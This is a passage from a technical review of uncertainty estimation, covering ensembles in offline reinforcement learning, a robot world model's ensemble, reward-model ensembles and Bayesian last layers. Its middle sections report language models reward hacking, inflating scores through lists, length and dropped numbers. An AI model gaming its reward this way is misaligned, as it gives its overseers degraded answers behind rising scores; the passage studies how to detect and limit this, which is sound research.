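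$$c_N = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right)$$

In this formula, $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and $\pi$ is the mathematical constant. The weight $c_N$ is about 0.6 for 2 networks, 1.6 for 10, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding networks is therefore an inefficient way to make the agent more cautious, since going from 10 to 500 less than doubles the weight.

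An and colleagues scored policies on 18 datasets from simulated robots, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The standard algorithm with two networks averaged 16.2, and SAC-N averaged 84.5. CQL, the previous leading method, averaged 73.7 in their reproduction. It lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions whether or not they are uncertain.

Five or fewer networks were enough on datasets that recorded a policy at many stages of its training. But SAC-N needed 200 to 500 networks on other datasets for the hopper, a one-legged robot. An and colleagues traced this to networks whose estimates all change in the same way when the action changes. Suppose an action has two components, and three networks give a recorded action the same value. Near that action, their estimates have slopes of (1, 0.3), (1, 0) and (1, −0.3) in the two components. If the policy changes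 only the second component, the networks disagree and the minimum of their estimates falls. If it increases only the first component, all three estimates rise equally, so the policy can move away from the data without any penalty.

Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a training term that penalizes similar slopes:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl\langle \nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\bigr\rangle$$

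The product in angle brackets is the cosine similarity of two networks' slopes, and $\eta$ is a weight the designer chooses. EDAC averaged 85.2 with fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks. It also outscored SAC-N, 52.1 to 9.5, on a small dataset of people controlling a robotic hand to align a pen. However, the size of the extra disagreement depends on $\eta$, so it doesn't measure how much the agent has left to learn.

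An and colleagues also found that random actions received much larger penalties than recorded ones. This is a fairly easy test, because a policy doesn't choose actions at random. The benchmark scores are stronger evidence, since they come from policies that could have learned to exploit the networks' errors.

The networks in SAC-N and EDAC are not fully independent, because they all learn from the same target. If three networks value the next action at 8, 10 and 12, all three train toward a target based on the lowest value, 8. This carries the pessimism back to earlier states, but not the disagreement. *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) argues that it matters in offline reinforcement learning whether ensemble members are independent. Large ensembles need more computation when their members are fully independent, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that SAC-N often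 needs a large ensemble to perform stably.

### A test of the Robotic World Model

The Robotic World Model (RWM) is a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Its successor, RWM-U, adds an ensemble of five predictors and uses a version of MOPO to subtract their disagreement from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that policies trained offline with this method work on real robots.

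Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the ensemble disagreement itself, using the developers' released checkpoint (the trained network) and new ensembles trained from scratch. The data were ten 20-second recordings of one robot.

On the released checkpoint, disagreement ranked errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 (1 means the two rankings match exactly) over simulated runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. Errors grow during a run, so a step counter would also rank them to some extent, but disagreement ranked them better at every run length from 8 steps up.

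The ensemble's spread was far too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. The spread would have to be 31 times as large to reach 68%. The required factor was 6.6 at one step and 42 at 368 steps, so no single penalty weight could correct the spread at every length.

One of the three causes Singh found is that the spread is too small even for a single step from a true recorded state, before any errors accumulate. Coverage for these single-step predictions was 16% on the released checkpoint. All the predictors may share some of this error, in which case their disagreement wouldn't reflect it.

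Each predictor also has its own small output layer but shares 89% of its parameters with the other four, so the predictors can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on to them. When Singh trained fully separate networks, the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps fell by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, so independence may not explain all of the improvement.

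The remaining cause is that RWM-U feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member after each step. Suppose a robot moves 1.3 cm per step, while one member predicts 1.0 cm and another 1.2 cm. If each continues from its own predictions, they predict positions of 100 and 120 cm after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If both restart from their average after every step, they predict 109.9 and 110.1 cm, with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The robot is actually at 130 cm, so the average prediction is 20 cm too low in both cases.

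When each member continued from its own predictions, coverage on the released checkpoint rose from 4.6% to 33%. Singh's own ensembles did better with the same change, and the separately trained ones did best:

| Ensemble | Members | Test runs | Coverage at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | 5 | 20 | 33% |
| Singh's, mostly shared network | 5 | 4 | 46% |
| Singh's, mostly shared network | 5 | 20 | 42% |
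| Singh's, separately trained | 5 | 4 | 60% |
| Singh's, separately trained | 3 | 20 | 48% |

The 60% is close to the target, but it comes from only four runs in two recordings. It is also unclear from the developers' files whether the released checkpoint was trained on the recordings used to test it. Singh's own ensembles were not trained on their test recordings.

Multiplying the spread by a different factor at each length restored one-sigma coverage on the released checkpoint. But two-sigma coverage at 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. On recordings that Singh's models had never seen, the corrections often failed in individual cases.

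Singh found a separate problem with the standard deviation that each ensemble member predicts. The training code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and penalizes the sample's squared distance from the true value $y$. On average this equals $(\mu-y)^2 + \sigma^2$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the data are. RWM-U's penalty doesn't use the predicted standard deviations, but the original MOPO penalty consists entirely of them, so it would shrink toward zero under this loss.

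These results cover one robot, one gait and one dataset, and Singh did not train any policies. They don't contradict the developers' report from real robots, since a penalty that ranks errors well may be enough to keep a policy away from the worst errors. But the 0.90 correlation comes from recorded trajectories. A policy trained against the penalty might visit states where the correlation is much weaker, and neither Singh's test nor success on real robots shows how often that happens.

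### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem arises in training language models. Developers often train a reward model on human preferences, then adjust a language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. After a while, the answers may get worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label the training data. They trained five smaller reward models on those labels, starting from the same pretrained network but with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

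In one experiment, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and returned the one with the highest combined score. Combining scores with the minimum or the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Using the mean did lead to overoptimization when those labels were wrong, because one member's large error can raise the mean.

With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on the KL divergence from the original language model did eliminate it. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

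Earlier work had suggested that disagreement among reward models might not track their errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next, and did no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

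### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this explanation by pretraining five language models with different random seeds. They fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. They could compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

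Preference data determine only the differences between a reward model's scores. If one model scores two answers 2 and 1 while another scores them 12 and 11, their scores imply the same preferences but are 10 apart for each answer. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that keeps the scores of each pair near zero. Without it, the minimum and standard deviation across ensemble members would be meaningless.

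All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. They disagreed more after a language model had trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Disagreement among models from the same pretraining run therefore understated the error. In a summarization task, summaries picked from many candidates for their highest mean score from an ensemble of separately pretrained models beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

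Even separate pretraining did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original text. When they trained a model for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Training with the individual reward models produced the same changes, so averaging the models could not prevent them.

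These errors are like the one on action C. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but optimization can push answers far past that boundary, where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way, because they also lack distance awareness.

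Their results are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, perhaps partly because the data differ. Ensemble members trained on labels from a single reward model with random errors are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Human preferences contain systematic patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every member can exaggerate.

Designers also have a reason to make ensembles less diverse, because pretraining each member separately takes so much compute. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one shared network with three small output layers and took the minimum score. This performed about as well as three separate reward models and used much less memory. RWM-U's predictors have a similar design. But the branching experiments with language models showed that members disagree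 much less when they share most of their training. Matching the performance of separate models doesn't show that either the shared network or the separate models would detect an error common to all their members.

### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, but it can still overoptimize. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, which adds pessimism with an ensemble. PEPO divides the preference data into separate parts and trains one low-rank adapter on each. It then takes the lowest probability that any ensemble member assigns to each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1.

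For example, suppose one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The lowest probabilities for the three answers are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The combined model gives the highest probability to the second answer, the only one to which both members give at least 0.3. A plain average would give the first and second answers the same probability. The full method also applies a correction to each member, which this example omits.

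The system can't list every possible answer, so it draws one from a single member. It accepts that answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the example, it accepts half of its draws. It accepts fewer when the members disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could reply "I do not know" after too many rejections.

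Adding members makes the minimum across the ensemble more pessimistic but leaves each member less data to learn from. Three members were enough for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Two were enough for two models with 7 billion, and adding more made both worse. The Llama model's answers beat those of the original model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent overoptimization. Ordinary DPO improved at first and then declined.

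Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose typical answers are well represented in the data, but only in the tabular case, where the number of prompts and answers is finite and the method can estimate each combination separately. The proof therefore doesn't cover the failure that Eisenstein and colleagues found, in which networks extrapolate in the same direction. Training the adapters on separate data also can't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset, and the adapters all start from the same language model.

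### How much error an ensemble can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much of the members' error disagreement can show. Suppose $J$ judges, which may be reward models or language models that grade answers, have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. If the judges' scores are on a common scale, then

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

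The error left in the mean and the disagreement between judges add up to $\sigma^2$, so any error that doesn't show up as disagreement stays in the mean. For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error left in the mean is 0.20 if their errors are uncorrelated, 0.60 if the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, and 0.92 if $\rho$ is 0.9. Disagreement in the same three cases is 0.80, 0.40 and 0.08. An agent that relies on disagreement therefore gets the weakest warning when the mean is least reliable. In a test with real reward models, four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would.

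Searching through more answers makes it easier to find one whose score is inflated by the error that remains after averaging the judges. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ answers and the errors have sufficiently thin tails, the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is roughly the variance of the error in the mean score. This bound excludes any offset shared by all answers to a prompt. With five judges, the bound is the same for 1,000 answers and uncorrelated judge errors as for ten answers and a correlation of 0.5 between judges' errors.

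Ensembles still had some benefit. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting answers by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference too small to be conclusive. The ensemble beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Taking the minimum score or penalizing uncertainty was not clearly better than taking the mean.

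Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates lists by two points, the scores are the same as if lists really were two points better. A designer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or answers that a program can check.

That evidence also contains errors, because when a designer uses a stronger judge as the standard, any random error in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Two standards with unrelated errors would solve this problem in theory, but the rankings of two such judges had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them was a poor standard for the open-ended prompts. Afrin and Shihab also derived a bound on the remaining error that doesn't assume Gaussian errors, but with 80 pairs of math answers it was too loose to be useful.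 They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

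## Bayesian last layers and the limits of learned features

An ensemble multiplies the computation, and when its members share most of their weights to reduce this, their predictions differ too little. A Bayesian last layer needs only one network. It treats everything up to the last hidden layer as a fixed function that converts inputs into features, and computes how uncertain the final weights, which turn those features into a prediction, remain given the data. In the simplest case this has an exact solution, but the solution covers only the final weights, so it misses whatever the features leave out.

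### Regression on features

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features, the list of numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for input $x$. In the model, the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, $y = w^\top\phi(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data arrive, each weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$.

Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs, and $t$ the list of their outcomes. Bayes' rule gives a posterior density for the weights proportional to

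$$\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac12\Bigl[\tfrac{\lVert t-\Phi w\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \tfrac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\tau^2}\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Collecting the quadratic terms gives its covariance $\Sigma$, and completing the square gives its mean $\bar w$:

$$\Sigma = \Bigl(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\tau^2}\Bigr)^{-1}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\,\Phi^\top t$$

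The prediction for a new input is linear in the weights, so its variance is

$$\underbrace{\phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

A cautious agent can therefore penalize the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

Suppose a network has two features, and both equal 1 in each of ten training examples. With $\sigma^2 = \tau^2 = 1$,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 10\\ 10 & 11\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.524 & -0.476\\ -0.476 & 0.524\end{pmatrix}$$

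For a new input with features (1, 1), the epistemic variance is 0.095. For features (1, −1), it is still 2, as before training, because the data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but give no information about their difference. Ten more examples of the same kind would lower the first variance to 0.049 and leave the second at 2.

If exactly one feature is 1 for each input and the rest are 0, the epistemic variance is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples with the same active feature. The variance then depends only on a visit count, like the one that gated linear networks approximate.

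The outcomes $t$ don't appear in $\Sigma$, so the epistemic variance stays the same even if the model's predictions are badly wrong, unless the designer re-estimates the noise. The model also adds the effects of its features. With 500 patients on drug A, 500 on drug B and none on both, the variance for a patient on both drugs is only 2/501, or about 0.004, because the model has no weight for an interaction between the drugs.

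### Three ways to fit the layer

The neural linear model applies the formula directly. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, trained a network to predict rewards, discarded its output weights and ran a separate Bayesian regression on its features for each action. They updated the regression after every step but the network only once every 20 steps. Each network update changed the features, so they had to recompute them for all past data.

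A Laplace approximation keeps a trained network's weights as the mean and sets $\Sigma$ to the inverse of the loss function's curvature at those weights. In directions where the loss rises steeply, the data constrain the weights tightly, so the variance is small. Gillis and Trappenberg list *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) as the work that made the approximation scalable for trained networks.

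For a classifier with two classes, the variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$ then softens the predicted probability. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use the approximation

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\bar w^\top\phi}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}$$

If $\bar w^\top\phi$ is 4, the original network's confidence is 98%. A variance of 10 reduces it to 86%. The sign of $z$ never changes, so the classifier chooses the same class as before and keeps its accuracy.

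Variational Bayesian last layers learn the features and the distribution of the final weights together. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, give the final weights a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and train the network to maximize

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Bigl[\log \mathcal N\bigl(y_i \mid \bar w^\top\phi_i,\sigma^2\bigr) - \frac{\phi_i^\top S\phi_i}{2\sigma^2}\Bigr] - \frac1T\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

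where $T$ is the number of training examples, $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is the prior. The middle term shrinks $S$ in directions that the data cover, and the last term pulls it back toward the prior. For fixed features, the best $S$ is exactly the $\Sigma$ above. In classification the objective is a looser bound, so the match is only approximate.

The computation grows with the square of the layer's width. A layer with 1,000 features needs a covariance matrix with a million entries for each class. Storing only the diagonal makes the growth linear but loses the correlations between weights. In the two-feature example, the best diagonal $S$ has entries of 1/11, which gives a variance of 0.18 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). The variance for (1, −1) should be 2, so the diagonal estimate is 11 times too small.

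This kind of diagonal approximation did well in Riquelme and colleagues' bandit experiments, sometimes better than the exact posterior. Those experiments reward efficient exploration, and an agent that underestimates its uncertainty only explores less, whereas a cautious agent that makes the same error may take an action it should have avoided.

### Different inputs with the same features

Two inputs with the same features get the same prediction and variance, no matter how different the inputs are. Suppose a network predicts braking distance from camera images, and its training data contain only dry and wet roads above freezing. Its features need to encode speed and wetness, but encoding ice would not reduce the training loss. If an icy road has the same features as a dry one, the last layer predicts the short braking distance of a dry road, with the same small variance. Training on more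 images of dry roads would reduce that variance further.

Researchers call this feature collapse, and Li and colleagues found the same problem in detectors based on feature distance. Some training methods make it worse. Deep kernel learning, for example, trains a network and a Gaussian process on its features together, and its objective includes a complexity penalty, the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. This penalty falls as inputs become more similar. For two inputs, the determinant is 1 when their similarity is 0 and 0.19 when it is 0.9. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that once the model fits the data, lowering this penalty pushes the features toward a single line.

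They tested two such methods on distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from photographs of house numbers. One had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, even though it classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its AUROC rose to 0.959 with a network that approximately preserves distances, and the other method's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The distance-preserving networks also had a different architecture, so preserving distances may not account for the whole improvement.

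### Preserving distance

The usual remedy is to make the network approximately preserve distances, so that inputs far from the training data also have features far from those of the training data. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction $g(h)$ to their input $h$. If the correction changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input does, with $c$ below 1, then

$$(1-c)\,\lVert h-h'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (h+g(h))-(h'+g(h'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert h-h'\rVert$$

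Spectral normalization enforces such a limit by rescaling a layer's weights whenever their largest stretching factor exceeds a chosen bound.

This rules out exact collapse, but the guarantee is loose. With $c$ = 0.5 and ten blocks, two inputs at distance 1 could end up between 0.001 and 58 apart. For $c$ of 1 or more, there is no lower limit. Hofman and colleagues set $c$ to 6 in their 2026 benchmark, so the guarantee doesn't cover the networks they tested. Other common layers can also break the guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization, which rescales signals inside the network, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and they extended the constraint to cover it.

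With a linear last layer, variance depends on the direction and length of the feature vector instead of its distance from the data, so preserving distance in the features isn't enough. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) therefore introduced SNGP, which combines spectral normalization with an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) describes the method as passing the network's features $f(x)$ through fixed random waves, $\psi(x) = \cos(Wf(x)+b)$, and applying the regression formula to $\psi$. Distant inputs have nearly unrelated values of $\psi$, so data about one provide little information about the other. The variance of a new input then grows with its distance from the training data in feature space, according to *A Simple Approach to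 Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022).

However, the number of waves is finite (1,024 in Hofman and colleagues' version). With enough data, the regression determines all their weights, and the variance shrinks everywhere, including where there are no data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the training data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on 1,000 examples, but when it was trained on a million from the same distribution, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where it had data.

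Their own method, DUE, avoids this problem by replacing the waves with inducing points, a small set of adjustable stand-ins for the training data. On CIFAR-10 it needed only ten inducing points and ran 3% slower than an ordinary classifier. It also outperformed the alternatives on a medical benchmark in which a model predicts a treatment's effect and defers uncertain cases to an expert.

Neither method solves the problem of choosing the right distance. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that distance between raw inputs isn't always meaningful, although the network has some freedom to learn a better one. For example, black ice may change only a few pixels, while a change in lighting alters nearly all of them. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would be more uncertain about the lighting than about the ice. *Transformed Latent Variable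 Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of distance-preserving constraint to prevent feature collapse in models with many outputs.

### Overconfidence far from the data

Most networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many regions, and the outermost regions extend to infinity. If an input moves away from the data in a straight line, the logit eventually grows in proportion to the distance, and confidence approaches 100%.

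Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this in classifiers with two classes. Suppose an input has a logit of 2 and a variance of 1. If its features grow by a factor of $\delta$, the logit becomes $2\delta$ and the variance $\delta^2$, so

$$z = \frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{1+\pi\delta^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}} \approx 3.2$$

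As the input moves away from the data, the agent's confidence still rises, from 84% to a limit of 96%, whereas the original network's confidence would approach 100%. The limit also depends on the amount of data. If a hundred times as much data reduces the variance at the starting point from 1 to 0.01, $z$ approaches 32, and the limit is again practically 100%.

The experiments used random noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100 or 2,000, far beyond the range of a real image. With pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, an ordinary network had an average confidence of 98.9% on this noise, and a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced it to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. With all ten classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, confidence after the same approximation was 17.4% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but 99.9% for one trained on handwritten digits. An approximation covering every layer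 reduced the digit network's confidence to 55.6%.

The researchers also chose the prior variance partly so that the network would be uncertain about random noise, which makes the test easier. But the last-layer version took only 1.7 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 100 to 151 for versions covering all layers.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig fix the remaining overconfidence by adding infinitely many ReLU features, which make the variance grow with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the example were $\delta^3$, the confidence would fall to 73% at ten times the original distance and to 58% at a hundred times. The extension works on trained networks and leaves predictions near the data unaffected. It still does not help when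 an unfamiliar input, like the icy road, has ordinary features.

### What the training data cannot set

Even when unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, their variance depends mostly on the prior. In the two-feature example, increasing the prior variance $\tau^2$ from 1 to 100 raises the variance at (1, 1) from 0.095 to 0.100, but raises the variance at (1, −1) from 2 to 200. The training examples all have features (1, 1), so they contain almost no information about which value is right.

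Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, turn this into a general result. They prove that the epistemic variance, divided by the noise variance, equals

$$\min_{\nu,\,e}\;\lVert\nu\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\,\lVert e\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi^\top\nu + e = \phi(x)$$

Here $\nu$ is a set of weights on the training examples, and $e$ is the part of the new input's features that the weighted examples don't reproduce. The weights must sum to 1 if the model has a constant term. The ratio $\tau^2/\sigma^2$ sets the penalty on $e$. The training data have no such leftover part, so fitting the ratio to them can make it far too small.

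To fix this, they train the network as usual and then raise this one ratio until predictions on separate validation data are as good as possible. On a problem with three training points, the fit to the training data hardly changed as the ratio increased, while predictions between the points improved considerably. In a larger simulation, their method gave better predictive distributions than a regression on fixed features or a fully Bayesian network. But the validation data must include situations that the training data lack. Young found the same difficulty in ensembles, where the spread in untrained directions depends on the starting weights.

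Fiedler and Lucia also view the determinant penalty more favorably than van Amersfoort and colleagues do. They argue that pressing the training features into a narrow subspace is useful because a new input can then stand out by leaving that subspace. Both arguments seem correct within limits. The penalty depends only on the training inputs, so whether a new input leaves the subspace or collapses into it depends on the network. If it collapses, $e$ is zero, and no value of the ratio will raise the input's variance.

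### Results in bandit problems

Riquelme and colleagues compared more than 50 configurations of Bayesian and other methods on contextual bandit problems. Most agents chose actions by Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the posterior and picks the best action under those weights. The best neural linear configuration had a mean rank of 17.4, compared with 28.7 to 30.7 for similar networks that always picked the action with the highest predicted reward.

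A Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs, with no neural network, had the best overall mean rank, 13.9. Learned features helped on problems that a linear model can't represent. On the statlog task, for example, the default neural linear agent had 0.9% of a random agent's regret, compared with 7.3% for the best-ranked linear method. But on the jester task the linear method did better, with 62% of a random agent's regret compared with 75% for the neural linear agent.

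Riquelme and colleagues attribute the neural linear model's success to its exact solution for the last-layer weights. Methods that learned the features and their uncertainty together often had to act before the uncertainty estimates had converged, which could lead to very bad decisions. A wrong estimate also affects which data the agent collects. An agent that keeps choosing one mediocre action will eventually have an accurate posterior for that action but almost no information about the others, so its estimates may look good even though it performs poorly.

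Their synthetic wheel problem tests exploration directly. Situations are points in a disk. One action pays about 1.2 everywhere and the other four usually pay 1.0, but in an outer ring one of those four pays 50. Ensembles of networks trained on different subsets of the data got stuck on the safe action, possibly because their members mostly agreed. The neural linear model did much better, and Harrison and colleagues' variational version improved on it. The table gives total regret as a percentage of a random agent's:

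| Situations with a large reward | Variational last layer | Neural linear | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 19% | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 4.8 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| 2% | 24.4 | 52.6 | 37.8 |

These agents sought out uncertain actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about an agent that avoids them.

### Results on images and text

Harrison and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They measured calibration on ordinary test images and the ability to distinguish those images from photographs of house numbers:

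| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.030 | 0.960 | 0.846 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.965 | 0.834 |
| Variational last layer | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.969 | 0.849 |
| Ensemble | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.947 | 0.812 |

The variational layer did well at detecting house numbers, but it didn't help with a subtler shift. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.795 for the ordinary network and 0.814 for the ensemble. Its detection score was the probability of the most likely class, so these figures don't directly test the posterior variance. A second version, which models the density of the features in each class, did much worse on house numbers when the researchers added it to an already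 trained network. Its AUROC was 0.729 for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.638 for the one trained on CIFAR-100.

In *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) used the variance of the predicted probabilities to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. On four pairs of datasets, last-layer Laplace did this with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96, but its confidence was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.66 and 0.75. On CIFAR-10 it was right 93% of the time with an ECE of 0.70, which is possible only if its average confidence was below 40%. An agent that asked for help whenever its confidence was below 90% would have asked about most of the images it classified correctly.

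In Harrison and colleagues' experiments, the same method on the same dataset had an ECE of 0.010. The difference may come from the prior variance, since Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a larger prior variance always lowers confidence. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that a last-layer posterior has the right scale.

Villecroze and colleagues' own method uses a flexible network to learn the distribution of the last layer's weights instead of assuming it is Gaussian. It fixed the calibration, with an ECE of 0.06 or less, but its AUROC was lower than last-layer Laplace's on three of the four pairs and equal on the fourth. Overall, it performed about as well as existing methods with similar computational needs, and worse than ensembles.

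Harrison and colleagues trained variational layers on features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With small training sets, these layers were better calibrated than an ordinary classifier on the same features. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles unfamiliar text.

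### Beyond the last layer

Some researchers argue that a last-layer posterior misses uncertainty in the earlier layers. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing a last-layer posterior with a posterior over all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained state. They drew each sample by starting the weights at random values near the trained ones and refitting the linear model, much as in Young's linear ensembles.

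The last-layer and all-layer posteriors performed about equally well on nine regression datasets and four image datasets. On film reviews, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters ranked its mistakes with an AUROC of 0.823 using the last layer and 0.842 using all layers, a difference within the noise. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and needed 21 GB of memory instead of 71. Ensembles were the strongest method on the image tasks where it was feasible to run them.

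Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. The evidence seems too narrow to support such a general claim. The regression and film-review tests used familiar data, and the image tests used ordinary collections of other photographs. None of the tests deliberately included inputs that differ in an important way but have the same final features. A posterior over all layers could in principle give such inputs different variances, because the variance would also depend on activations in earlier layers.

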